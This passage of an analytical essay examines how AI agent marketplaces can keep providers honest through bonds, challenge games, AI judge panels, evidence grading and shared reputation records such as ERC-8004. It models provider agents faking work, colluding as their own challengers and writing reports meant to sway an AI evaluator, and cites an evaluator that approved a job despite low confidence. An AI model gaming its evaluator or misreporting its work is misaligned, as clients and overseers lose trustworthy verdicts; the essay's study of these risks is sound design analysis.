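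Appeals also become less useful. New verifiers can correct a mistaken computation by running the same step again, but on a matter of opinion they may share the first panel's mistake. A ruling may then go unchallenged only because nobody expected to win. Shi and Joo ask for verifiers who are independent of one another and for published standards on questions such as whether the spirit of a task outweighs its letter. They also limit the protocol to "tractably falsifiable tasks", which excludes much of the work that no machine can test, because that work is also hard to prove wrong.

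### When the provider is also the challenger

Rewarding challengers from a provider's bond lets a cheating provider recover part of that bond. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes a provider that secretly runs a challenger account. When an honest challenger files a complaint, the provider has its own account challenge the result too and lets that account win. If the winner receives a share α of the bond, the provider loses only the remaining 1 − α. Lee reports that α is close to one in most rollups. Even a provider without such an account can auction the right to win first, and competing challengers will bid most of their reward for it.

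On the sorting job, a colluding provider that recovers its whole bond loses only its $10 payment. With a one-in-five chance of being checked, its expected loss is $2, so faking the work to save $4 is profitable. The usual remedy is to burn (destroy) part of the bond. The table shows the bond the job needs if audits keep q at one in five. The last column assumes that half of the bond goes to the winning challenger and the rest is burned.

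| How the dispute ends | Challenger is independent | Provider can pose as the challenger |
|---|---|---|
| A computation (d = 1, f = 0) | $10 | $20 |
| An opinion (d = 0.8, f = 0.2) | $23 | $70 |

The $70 is so high because a cheating provider recovers half of its bond, while an honest provider that the verifiers wrongly find guilty loses its whole bond to a stranger. Such mistakes would cost honest providers an average of $3.20 per job, out of a profit of $4.

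Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that paying only the first successful challenger either fails or needs a bond that grows with the number of challengers. They propose paying everyone who files a valid challenge and burning the rest of the cheat's bond. If a check costs $1, five accounts collude with the cheat, and the cheat must lose at least three-quarters of its bond, a $20 bond is enough. With twelve challengers, including the five colluders, each receives $1 and the protocol burns the remaining $8. The colluders recover $5, so the cheat loses $15 overall.

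That works in theory, but twelve checks cost $12 on a job that creates $9 of value, and the payments cover this cost only when there is a fraud to find. The model also assumes that colluders run fewer than half of the challenger accounts, although one actor can open as many as it can afford deposits for. Paying for audits separately seems better for small jobs, because the reward from the bond can then be tiny. Arbitrum's documentation lists a bounty of 1% of confiscated bonds, plus reimbursement for honest defenders, so a colluding cheat can recover little.

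### Frivolous challenges

If the verifiers wrongly reject 20% of honest work, a challenger can profit by contesting honest jobs at random. It wins the $23 bond one time in five, or about $4.70 per challenge on average. Requiring the challenger to post its own bond of about $6, which it loses the other four times, removes the profit. Truebit puts half of a losing challenger's deposit into its jackpot fund and gives the other half to the provider as compensation for defending the work.

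The challenger's bond also discourages some honest complaints. Suppose the provider faked a tenth of the batch and the verifiers would rule against it only one time in four. A challenger that has found the fakes can expect to gain less than 50 cents after paying for its check, so modest cheating will often go unreported.

Even a failed challenge delays payment, and the delay may be what the challenger wants. Arbitrum's system limits it to about 12.8 days.

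### Agents with little capital

The major rollups allow roughly seven days for challenges. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) advises agents that move money out of a rollup to plan for a wait of days. If the sorting market used the same period, a provider that did ten jobs a day with a $23 bond on each would have about $1,600 tied up to earn $40 a day. Coming up with the $1,600 would be harder for the provider than covering the interest, which at 10% a year is less than 50 cents a day.

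Larger jobs raise the barrier further. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, calculates that an honest agent on a $100,000 mission must lock up about $376,000 until the work is done. On Arbitrum, anyone who posts a result must deposit 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency, although the Arbitrum Foundation describes service fees meant to offset the lost interest.

Both *AgentCity* and Arbitrum propose pools in which many small participants jointly fund a bond. Arbitrum gives honest parties about 6.4 days to raise the money for a challenge this way. They do not need to trust one another because a contract holds the funds. Pools suit challengers because members can check for themselves that the disputed result is wrong before they contribute.

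Pooled bonds suit providers less well, because slashing then falls mostly on the other members. A provider that contributes 50 cents to a $23 bond can lose only $10.50, including its payment, but the honesty condition requires it to have $33 at risk. The pool has to make up the difference by expelling members that cheat, and expulsion deters a provider only if it expects more work and cannot rejoin under a new name. Gatta and colleagues therefore treat stakes as a complement to reputation.

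## The view that someone must judge whether the work was good enough

On this view, most valuable work raises the same difficulty as the letter amending a contract, which could be filed under either "contracts" or "correspondence". People order legal drafts, market reports and software in ordinary language, and when the result disappoints them, they argue about what the words meant and whether the work was good enough. An agent that buys for them passes on their wording, including whatever it leaves unclear.

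Even designs built on proof leave room for someone to judge quality. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, a companion to the VCAP draft, says that about 40% of cases at Kleros, an online court with paid jurors, depend on how an ambiguous specification is interpreted. Under the draft's rules, software settles disputes over broken signatures or expired permissions, while arbitrators hear complaints about quality and cases in which the work complies with the wording but is unfit for its purpose.

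Better tests would prevent some of these disputes. The ADRP draft requires a tool that turns a client's plain English into automatic checks, and warns that without one the protocol would not be economically viable for purchases under $10. Such a tool would still have to interpret an ambiguous word such as "sorted".

Human judges cost too much for a $10 job, but AI judges could be cheap enough. At Xu's price of a tenth of a cent per query, a model could check a random 50 of the sorted documents for about five cents, so a marketplace could afford to judge every batch. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of sham work and 20% of honest work. If every job is judged (q = 1), the honesty condition requires a penalty of $4 ÷ 0.6, or $6.67, which the $10 in escrow already covers. When verifiers of the same quality checked only one job in five, the provider needed a bond of about $23. A cheap, mediocre judge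 that checks every job can therefore replace the bond, which lets providers with no capital enter the market.

But honest providers pay for its mistakes. One good batch in five fails and the provider loses its $10, an average loss of $2 per job, or half its profit.

### Who judges, who pays and who can appeal

Under ERC-8183, the client names a single evaluator when it creates the job, and nobody can appeal the evaluator's decision. If the evaluator does nothing before the deadline, the client can get its money back. In the reference code that Crapis and colleagues publish with the draft, the evaluator earns a fee only if it approves the work, and the fee comes out of the provider's payment. An evaluator that depends on these fees has a reason to approve doubtful work.

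The evaluator also has no way to abstain. A contributor to the forum thread on the draft by Crapis and colleagues describes an evaluator that rated its confidence as insufficient but still marked the job complete. CryptoSlate's *Can crypto protect us against the growing web of economic AI agents?* argues that whoever controls evaluation will control the marketplace. That seems right for trades between strangers, who would have to accept whichever evaluators other traders already use.

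Most of the verdicts that contributors report in the thread come from trials. In April 2026 an automated evaluator rejected a job on a test network after scoring the provider 58. In another test, Claude and two other models judged one deliverable. Two approved it, one found the evidence insufficient, and the evaluator rejected the work. Participants know of one production deployment, whose developer calls it a beta and advises users to keep less than $100 in each wallet until an outside audit.

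Kleros uses a jury instead of a single evaluator. According to a presentation published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, people stake a token called PNK to become eligible. Kleros draws jurors at random for each case. They study the evidence and vote independently, and the losing party pays them. A party can appeal to a jury twice the size plus one if it puts up the larger jury's fees. Jurors can lose part of their stake, which discourages them from voting without reading the evidence but also makes ambiguous cases risky for honest jurors. Kleros is studying penalties that adjust to the difficulty of the case.

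Of the three designs, Kleros has by far the longest record. In its 2025 review, Kleros counts 508 disputes in its Curation Court, 235 of them in 2025. Jurors there decide whether an entry, such as a name tag for a blockchain address, meets the rules of a public list. Kleros also counts nearly 120 cases from the cryptocurrency exchange Lemon, nearly 15 from the consumer office in the Argentine city of Junín and three from a pilot in Mendoza province. These cases involved ordinary consumers and neighbours. Kleros has since published instructions that let AI agents use its court and begun testing a separate court with AI jurors.

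Internet Court was aimed at agents from the start. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), which discloses a business tie to a company in the story, reports that it launched on 10 July 2026 as an open standard backed by 27 companies. The standard links existing protocols for identity, contracts and payment, and leaves disputes to GenLayer, Kleros and another service, UMA. GenLayer, whose foundation leads the project, runs a network of validators that use different AI models.

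Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026), a set of instructions for agents from before the launch, describes how a case proceeds:

1. One agent writes a statement for the jury to evaluate, such as "the deliverable meets the agreed specification". It adds guidelines for the jury and rules on evidence, and puts money in escrow.
2. The other agent accepts the agreement.
3. If both later propose the same outcome, the contract settles at once.
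4. If they disagree, each submits evidence, and the AI jury finds for one side or returns "undetermined".

If the jury cannot decide, the money goes to the agreement's creator, so a provider that accepts a client's vague statement risks not being paid. Evidence must be plain text, without files or links, and the sample agreement limits each side to 10,000 characters. A few thousand sorted documents would not fit, so the jury would have to decide largely on what the two agents said about them.

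In GenLayer, one validator proposes a result, and the others run the case themselves and vote in secret. The majority decides. Anyone can then appeal by posting a bond. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains that each further appeal doubles the number of validators, until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Appellants earn a reward if they succeed and may lose the bond if they fail. The original user, the appellant or a third party can pay for the appeal to be run.

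There is still little evidence of how well this works. TokenPost puts a typical final ruling at under 30 minutes, and GenLayer Labs' chief executive spoke on Unchained of escalating a dispute to as many as 1,500 validators, but these figures describe only speed and capacity. The March instructions cover a test network with mock dollars, and The Sociable's launch report lists partners and protocols but no decided dispute. The closest example to paid work is Rally, a marketing service whose beta version uses GenLayer's validators to judge social media posts against a campaign's rules, according to VentureBeat's *GenLayer launches a new method to incentivize people to market your brand*. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, has similar plans. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports that Circle wants AI jurors to work alongside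 human arbitrators, but Circle's chief executive did not describe the system as live.

### Ninety-nine disputes from Lemon

The best available comparison of AI judges on real disputes uses the Lemon cases. Lemon operates in Latin America and sends Kleros some of its customers' complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and card charges. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer article by three members of Kleros, reports the results of giving 99 of these cases to AI models. Each model acted as a juror and received the same files and decision rules as the human jurors.

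| Judge | Decided for the customer | Decided for Lemon |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The human jurors' results were closer to Opus 4.7's than to ChatGPT's. The two versions of Claude reached the same verdict in 88 cases (88.9%), but nearly all the verdicts favoured Lemon, so two judges with these win rates would agree about 82% of the time even if they decided independently. Of the 14 customers who won before the older version, only four also won before the newer one.

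The changes were also one-sided. Ten of the 11 verdicts moved towards Lemon, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 85 times. The model's reasoning in one case points to the cause. A customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card unused since 2022, and Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the charge to the customer. The older version treated this as a strong sign of fraud. The newer version also rated Lemon's defence as weak but still required the customer to prove the claim.

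Nobody knows the right answers in these cases, so the experiment measures agreement and can't directly measure accuracy. Both readings of the card dispute are defensible, and a contract could settle which one applies by stating who has the burden of proof. If it doesn't, the choice of model determines the outcome. A company that knows which model favours it can write that model into its terms, but an update to the model may still change the outcome. An ERC-8183 job has the same weakness, because it fixes the evaluator's address but not the model behind it.

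The three Kleros members recommend disclosing the model and its version, letting parties object to it, and using panels of several models. Kleros sells panels, so it has an interest in the last recommendation, but the argument for panels can be checked with arithmetic.

### What a panel adds

If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right when at least three of them are:

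10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, on which GenLayer bases its appeals. With 11 such judges, the figure rises to about 98.8%.

AI judges may not be independent, because they learn from much the same text and read the same file. Suppose 15% of jobs contain something that misleads every model, such as an unusual filing convention. Each model can still be right 80% of the time overall if it judges 94% of the remaining jobs correctly. A majority of five is then right in only 84.8% of cases, which loses about two-thirds of the gain that five independent judges would give over one. Adding more judges cannot raise the figure above 85%.

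The table applies this to the sorting job if the panel judges every batch. The last column uses the ADRP draft's 10% filing fee, which is $1 here. It assumes that a client who received good work complains anyway and loses the whole fee if the complaint fails.

| Panel | Correct verdicts | Smallest penalty that deters a sham | Honest provider's average loss per job | Client's average gain from a false complaint |
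|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | $6.67 | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Five independent judges | 94.2% | $4.52 | $0.58 | −$0.36 |
| Five judges who share some errors | 84.8% | $5.74 | $1.52 | $0.67 |

The $10 in escrow deters a sham in every row, so a panel adds little protection for the client. Honest providers gain much more, because five independent judges cut their losses by more than two-thirds and make false complaints unprofitable. If the judges share errors, false complaints become profitable again, and the filing fee would have to rise to nearly $1.80 to deter them.

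Requiring more votes to reject work protects honest providers but lets more shams through. The evaluator that rejected work after two of its three models had approved it seems to require unanimous approval. With independent models that are each right 80% of the time, that rule catches 99% of shams but also rejects 49% of honest work. The ADRP draft instead requires four votes out of five to overturn a delivery's automatic record. With five independent judges of the same accuracy, that rule would wrongly condemn fewer than 1% of honest providers and let about 26% of shams through.

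Larger panels help only on questions that most judges get right. If each judge has a 40% chance of being right about the amending letter, the majority of a five-judge panel is right 32% of the time, and the majority of a 1,500-judge panel is almost never right. Appealing to a larger panel would then make a wrong verdict look more certain.

GenLayer's incentives may also make its validators less independent. According to TokenPost, validators earn rewards when they vote with the majority, so a validator can do well by running the most popular model and predicting how the others will vote. This can happen without bribery or trickery, which are separate dangers.

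The Lemon verdicts suggest that a mixed panel would reproduce a leaning shared by most of its models. If the three models had voted together, the customer would have won between four and seven of the 99 cases, depending on which customers ChatGPT favoured. Under Opus 4.7, the model closer to the human jurors, the customer won 14.

### Grading the evidence

An opinion is not a verifiable verdict by itself. If the judge is an open model, an outsider may be able to rerun it and confirm that it gave this verdict, but the verdict could still rest on nothing more than the provider's word. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan address this in RAILS, the clearing protocol they propose. They don't accept an AI judge's opinion alone as grounds for settlement, partly because such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers like their own. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

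1. Before the work starts, the parties sign a description of the task, its acceptance criteria and an admissibility floor, the lowest grade of evidence on which money may move.
2. The provider collects evidence as it works, and each item carries its origin and grade. Outside sources, such as a server that runs tests, add their items directly.
3. Several verifiers examine the evidence. They might include a program that checks constraints, an AI judge and a human. Each gives a verdict, a level of confidence and the evidence it relied on.
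4. The protocol combines the verdicts and gives more weight to those based on higher-grade evidence.
5. The settlement stays provisional until the evidence meets the floor, the confidence is high enough, the verifiers' conflicts are resolved and the time for appeals has passed.

Soundness, the paper's name for the intended guarantee, means that no financially material settlement rests on evidence below the floor. Suppose the parties to the sorting job exclude evidence that only one of them vouches for. Then the $10 can't be released on the provider's log alone or refunded on the client's complaint alone. An outsider can check from the record whether the protocol followed this rule, without having to judge where the amending letter belongs.

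Soundness limits what evidence a verdict may rest on, but judges can still misread good evidence. The guarantee also depends on honest grading of the evidence. If someone labels a provider's own log as independent evidence, the settlement will still pass the check. The provider also assembles most of the file, so it can leave out evidence against itself unless an outside source supplies it.

The floor is a practical problem for a $10 job because the settlement can't become final until somebody pays for evidence that neither side controls. A low floor avoids the delay but gives up most of the protection. Parties would probably set a high floor for a supply contract and a very low one for sorting documents.

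### Separating the provider's report from its grade

Providers usually send some explanation with their work, and an AI judge that reads it may grade the explanation instead of the work. Companies have long guarded against a similar risk by dividing duties. Nick Szabo's essay *Distributing Authorities and Verifying Their Claims* (Nakamoto Institute) describes a business in which different people handle deliveries, sales and payments. Each reports every transaction to accounting, so no one can commit fraud alone.

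Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proposes a similar division for paid advice, called settlement factorization. The client may use everything in a provider's report to decide what to do. But the label that determines the provider's payment, such as pass or fail, must come from evidence outside that report, such as hidden tests, execution records or a later audit. In the sorting job, a second model that has not seen the provider's notes or labels could prepare the answers for the 50-document test described earlier.

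Some influence may still leak into the label. Della Penna shows that honest reporting survives if

γ > D + 2Lε

The terms have precise meanings:

- γ is the margin for honesty, the amount by which a truthful report earns more than a false one when the provider cannot influence the label.
- D is the most the provider can gain from swaying the client's decision itself, for example by winning follow-up work.
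- L is the label sensitivity, the most that the payment can change when the label changes. It is narrower than the L in the honesty condition, which also counts future business.
- ε is the leakage, the most that the provider's own report can change the probability of any set of labels, given the client's decision. Statisticians call this measure total variation.

Influence over the label can therefore reduce the margin for honesty by at most 2Lε. This bound is the sum of two effects, each at most Lε. A provider can gain from a false report that shifts the label in the provider's favour. A provider can also lose from a truthful report if the judge is biased against its content, which tempts the provider to write what the judge favours. Della Penna constructs a case in which both effects reach Lε, so no smaller bound holds in general.

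In the sorting job, suppose one judge, right 80% of the time, decides every batch, and $10 depends on its verdict. An honest provider then expects to be paid 0.6 × $10, or $6, more than a cheat. Substituting the $4 that a sham saves for D gives the condition 6 > 4 + 20ε, which holds only if the provider's explanation can shift the chance of a pass by less than 10 percentage points. With five independent judges, the limit is about 24 points.

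A bigger bond has a limited effect because it raises both the margin and the value of influencing the judge. With the single judge, no bond is large enough to satisfy the condition once leakage reaches 30 points. In Della Penna's terms, higher stakes can outbid an interest in the decision but cannot make up for a captured evaluator.

A marketplace could reduce the leakage by settling a random share of jobs on a label that the provider cannot influence. Doing this for one job in five would reduce a leakage of 10 points to an effective eight. Della Penna argues that testing a judge from the outside cannot certify that its leakage is small when there are many possible labels, and recommends differential privacy instead, which adds enough randomness to limit how far any one report can affect the result.

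Collusion and evaluator quality remain separate problems under factorization. If the second model always files amending letters under "correspondence", it will mark down a provider that correctly filed them under "contracts", even though nobody has influenced it.

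## The view that a shared record of past verdicts is enough

All the verdicts so far have moved money already set aside in escrow or as a bond. On this view, nobody needs to set money aside if later clients can look up the verdict. A provider that cheats loses the jobs those clients would have given it, and the lost profit serves as L in the honesty condition.

The main attraction of a shared record is that providers do not need the capital for a bond. A provider that expects six more sorting jobs already has $24 of profit to lose by cheating. A shared record puts that profit at risk even if the jobs would come from six strangers, whereas without one, the provider would risk only the jobs it expected from the client it cheated.

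Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, prove that shared knowledge of past behaviour can keep traders honest even if no two of them meet often. If everyone knows how everyone else has behaved, and traders care enough about later profits, honesty is more profitable because a trader's next partner will punish them for cheating the last one. They also prove that traders who never meet twice and know nothing of each other's past will all cheat at every opportunity. Informing everybody about everything would be very expensive in a large market, so they ask how little information is enough to keep traders honest.

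### The law merchant

Their answer is a model of the law merchant, the commercial code that medieval European traders developed and private judges administered. It also draws on the Champagne fairs, a centre of international trade in the 12th and 13th centuries, where merchants brought samples and often promised to deliver the rest later. If a merchant went home and broke the promise, the judge could not seize anything.

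In the model, honest trade earns each side a profit of 1. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Every trade is with a new partner and goes as follows:

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Both learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. They trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
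3. A trader who paid for a query may appeal to the judge, at cost C.
4. If the appellant was honest and the partner cheated, the judge awards the appellant J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs f(J), which is at least J because it can be expensive to transfer wealth.
6. The judge records any refusal and reports it to whoever asks later.

The proposed code of conduct is to query before every trade, to deal honestly only if both sides have queried and neither has an unpaid judgment, to appeal when cheated, and to pay what the judge awards. A trader with an unpaid judgment stops querying, and nobody deals honestly with it again. Following the code is an equilibrium exactly when

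(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

Here δ is what a profit of 1 at the next trade is worth today. It is close to 1 for patient traders who trade often. The present value of earning 1 at every later trade is δ/(1 − δ).

The left-hand inequality gives a cheat a reason to pay the judgment. Paying costs f(J) now, while refusing forfeits all later trades, each worth 1 − Q after the query fee. The right-hand inequality requires f(J) to be at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, because otherwise traders would cheat and pay the judgment. The judgment must also cover the cost of an appeal, C, since a victim cannot undo its loss and will appeal only if it expects to get at least C back. If the judgment is too large, the cheat will refuse to pay it, and the victim will have no reason to appeal.

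If everyone follows the code, nobody has an unpaid judgment and queries find nothing. Traders would be tempted to skip the query to save the fee, and then nobody would notice a cheat. This is much like the verifier's dilemma. The law merchant avoids it by refusing to hear appeals from anyone who did not query. A trader that skips the query has no protection, so its partner, knowing this, will cheat. Querying is therefore worthwhile as long as it costs less than the profit from one honest trade.

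Milgrom and colleagues give numerical examples in which the system works under surprisingly bad conditions. In one, honest trade earns a profit of 1, cheating earns 7, a query costs 1/3, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in transfer. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 and gives the victim 3 is then just enough to sustain honest trade, provided δ is at least 0.9. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so traders pay only the query fee and never the costs of appeal or transfer.

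The judge could abuse this position by threatening to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless it pays a bribe. In another equilibrium that Milgrom and colleagues describe, traders expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand at every later trade. They refuse and miss one trade, and the judge loses a fee. This requires

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ)

In the example just given, the limit on α is about 6.3, so a temptation of 7 is slightly too high, and δ would have to rise to about 0.91. Bribes from traders who really have unpaid judgments seem harder to prevent, and the paper doesn't solve that problem. A public blockchain would help because a judge cannot hide a verdict once it is recorded there, although the judge can still take money for not issuing one.

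### A law merchant for the sorting job

Suppose looking up a partner costs each agent 10 cents, an appeal costs $1, and the judge awards $11, the price of the job plus the appeal fee. Sending money electronically costs almost nothing, so f(J) is also about $11. This exceeds the $4 a provider saves by delivering sham work and the $10 a client keeps by refusing to pay for good work.

An honest provider now earns $3.90 per job, so it will pay the judgment if it expects the equivalent of at least 2.8 more jobs. The client gains $4.90 per job, so it will pay if it expects the equivalent of at least 2.2 more. These are low requirements for agents that trade every day, and neither side has to post a bond.

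Software also suits the scheme because it can look up every partner, which people would find tedious. A principal can instruct its program never to hire an agent with an unpaid judgment. Refusing is also in the client's interest, because a provider with no future trade left to lose has no reason to be honest.

But the judge in the model is never wrong. If it condemned one honest provider in five, a client with a good batch would profit from a false appeal, as with the single AI judge considered earlier. An honest provider that was condemned could at least clear its name by paying $11 and continue trading.

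### The three registries of ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* is the main attempt to build a shared record for agents. Its identity registry gives each agent a blockchain token that points to a file listing the agent's services, where to reach them, and which kinds of trust it supports. The owner can sell the token or change the file. Gatta and colleagues call this a protocol identity and distinguish it from an economic identity, which the registry does not provide. A provider with a bad reputation may therefore be able to register again.

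The reputation registry holds feedback from clients. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. A client posts a number and up to two tags saying what it measures, such as "uptime". The client can also link to a longer file with details of the task and proof of payment. The contract rejects ratings from an agent's own controllers. Clients can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, marked as withdrawn. Anyone can attach a response to a rating.

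The validation registry was meant to hold checked verdicts. Under the draft by De Rossi and colleagues, the process has three steps:

1. The provider names a validator and links to the inputs and outputs of the job, with a hash that fixes them.
2. The validator checks the work. It might rerun the job with money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof or a hardware attestation, or act as a trusted judge.
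3. It records a result from 0 to 100, optionally with a link to its evidence. It can update the result later, for example when a provisional finding becomes final.

Other contracts can read the result, so an escrow program could release payment based on it. The original 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues stored only pending requests, and only for a limited time.

This registry does not appear to have gone live since May 2026. In late April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as pending on every main network while a working group finished the procedure for hardware attestations. Xiong and colleagues found no deployment as of 13 May. On 11 June another blockchain, 0G, was added to the standard's official code repository, but 0G Labs (2026) names only the identity and reputation registries in that deployment.

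Test networks are further along, and Nillion runs a network of validators on one. A developer in the discussion thread on the draft by De Rossi and colleagues describes a challenge game like Truebit's that records 100 for a provider that wins and 0 for one that cheats.

Even with all three registries running, *ERC-8004* would lack several parts of the law merchant's system:

| Law merchant | Equivalent for agents | What *ERC-8004* provides |
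|---|---|---|
| Query | The client's program reads the provider's record | Anyone can read it, but nobody has to |
| Appeal | The client takes the evidence to a verifier | The client can post feedback, but only the provider can request validation |
| Judgment | A finding with a sum to pay | A number from 0 to 100 |
| Payment | A refund | The provider can attach proof of a refund to the feedback |
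| Record of refusal | A list of unpaid judgments | No separate field |
| Boycott | Programs refuse to hire the provider | Each client makes its own rule |

The most important gap is that the client has no appeal, because only the provider can request validation. A provider that delivered a sham has no reason to do so, and any provider that does request validation chooses the validator. The validation registry would therefore contain mostly favorable verdicts. A marketplace could fix this by requiring providers to agree in advance that the client may start a validation, with a validator both accept.

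### Ratings and verdicts

Suppose a client gives the sorting provider 72 out of 100 with the tag "quality". A later client can't tell whether 72 is a good score, what the first client expected, or whether it opened the files. Proof of payment would confirm the sale, but the score would still be the first client's opinion.

A recorded verdict on the same job might include the number of labels that matched the hidden answers (46 of 50), the agreed pass mark (45), and the location of the answers and the delivered files. The later client can then count the matches itself and apply a stricter pass mark if it thinks 45 is too low.

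Ratings are also hard to combine. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found tags as different as liveness, trust and helpfulness in 980 feedback records on the first 10,000 agents registered on Ethereum. Liu explains that the design deliberately avoids a single universal score. An average across such tags means very little. The law merchant's record is much simpler because it shows only whether an agent has an unpaid judgment.

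Several developers in the standard's discussion thread want to move in this direction, and one asks for "measurements, not ratings". Another computes reputation from completed escrows, lost bonds and the outcomes of disputes. Anyone can check these facts, but a completed escrow shows only that the client paid, and the client may be a second account belonging to the provider.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) gives an example of a fully checkable record. The system scores AI agents on forecasts of real events, using yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each agent first publishes a hash of its forecasts combined with a secret number. After the deadline it reveals both, and a contract checks them against the hash, so no agent can copy a rival's forecasts or change its own later. When the outcomes are known, the contract calculates the scores, which accumulate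 in the *ERC-8004* reputation registry.

The basic measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an agent forecasts 80% and the event happens, its score is 0.2² = 0.04. If the market price implied 60%, the market's score is 0.16, and the agent's edge over the market is 0.12. An agent gains nothing by misstating its belief. If the true chance is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while forecasting 90% gives 0.25.

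Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published forecasts, prices and outcomes. They still have to trust the source of the outcomes, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent.

Even with perfect scores, it takes many forecasts to detect skill, because luck plays a large part in any single one. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. Their reported results come from a simulation, and live results are to follow.

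Verdicts on paid work have a similar problem if the judge makes mistakes. With the AI judge that rejects 20% of honest batches and 80% of shams, a provider that fakes one batch in ten will fail 26% of the time, compared with 20% for an honest one. To catch 80% of such providers while suspecting no more than 5% of honest ones, a client needs about 290 verdicts on each provider. A new provider has none, and one that occasionally fakes a batch could go unnoticed for months.

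### Merchants who relied on reputation

Historians dispute that reputation kept even medieval and early modern traders honest. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions, not private arrangements, enforced contracts at the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues themselves mention that the fairs controlled entry and exit and locked up merchants caught cheating. This evidence does not affect the mathematics, but it removes the best-known example.

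Kadens (2019), in *The Dark Side of Reputation*, goes further and argues that reputation helped people commit fraud. She uses English court records from the early 17th century, several of which describe what is now called a bust-out. The fraudster builds up good credit, uses it to buy as much as possible, moves the goods out of reach and leaves the sellers unpaid.

William Barkam, a cloth dealer in Norfolk, owed his London suppliers £835 by the end of 1609 and was hiding from them. According to their complaint, Edward Moore, a local businessman who later became mayor of the town, gave him £100 and sent him back to buy more, paying about a fifth in cash. The suppliers thought Barkam had money again and lent him another £460. Moore took most of the goods, and Barkam fled.

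In another case, 18 clothiers sold 147 cloths to Thomas Moxon, mostly on credit, and lost £1,343. One of their London agents had asked another agent, who thought Moxon was honest, and an associate of Moxon's said he would trust him with £500. The clothiers also wrongly believed that Moxon was a citizen of London and a member of the Merchant Adventurers, a powerful trading company. They could have learned from the Custom House that he had never exported anything, but they asked only after he had disappeared. Kadens doubts that Moxon planned a bust-out from the start, but either way the clothiers clearly failed to check.

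She gives several reasons why reputation misled people. Reputation describes past conduct, so it can't show that someone has just decided to cheat. People with accurate information often kept it to themselves. One merchant's agent in Germany knew that a trader's credit was worthless but asked that the news be kept secret, and other merchants lost money when the trader failed. A rumour could also ruin an honest man. A cattle buyer named Grigg complained that his word had been good for £20 to £40 until a seller accused him of planning a fraud, after which his neighbours hardly trusted him for £5.

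Defenders of a shared record can answer much of this. The merchants Kadens describes relied on gossip and appearances, while a register of verdicts would show what a judge had found and why. Secrets would be harder to keep, and an accused trader could point to the evidence. The clothiers didn't bother to visit the Custom House, but an agent can make an equivalent check in a fraction of a second. It also has a reason to check, because under the law merchant's rule a trader that does not check cannot appeal.

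Kadens also found that people stayed in business after courts had convicted them of fraud. Moxon's associates seem to have done so, although the court fined them and ordered them to prison until they had repaid the clothiers. This can still fit the law merchant model, in which traders boycott only those with unpaid judgments, but it is harder to reconcile with a system that expects clients to shun anyone with a bad verdict.

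The bust-out is harder to answer, because an accurate record makes it possible. Suppose a provider has passed every check and expects 20 more sorting jobs, worth $78 in profit after query fees. In the model it takes one job at a time, and the judge rules before the next one begins. A real agent could accept 100 prepaid jobs in an hour, save $400 by faking them all, and leave before the first verdict appears. At $4 saved per job, faking pays once the provider can take 20 jobs at a time, because the $80 it saves exceeds the $78 in profit it gives up.

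Clients can limit this if the record also lists unfinished jobs. Each of Moxon's clothiers could then have seen what he owed the other 17. With $78 at stake, clients would ask for escrow on new jobs once the provider had 19 prepaid jobs open. They would also need escrow or a bond for any single job on which a sham would save the provider more than $78. The limit fails if the provider has secretly decided to leave the market, because it then has no future profit to lose. So a record is enough for small jobs from providers that intend to stay, but clients have to guess which ones do.

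Kadens suggests that English merchants could risk relying on doubtful reputations because they could sue afterwards. If so, reputation worked partly because courts were available.

### Records from other kinds of work

A client looking for someone to negotiate a supply contract may find a provider with 500 passing verdicts for sorting documents. Those passes are little evidence of its skill at negotiation. They may not be much evidence of its honesty either, because cheating is easier to detect in sorting than in negotiation. A test against 50 hidden labels catches almost every sham sorting job, so even a dishonest provider would do the work. In a negotiation, the client may never learn that a better price was available.

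An unpaid judgment is probably more useful than a pass for predicting how a provider will behave on other kinds of jobs. A provider that refuses to refund a sorting client has shown that it values its future trade at less than $11, which is worth knowing before hiring it for anything. Passes are most informative about similar jobs with similar stakes and checks, so the record should describe each job, its stakes and its checks.

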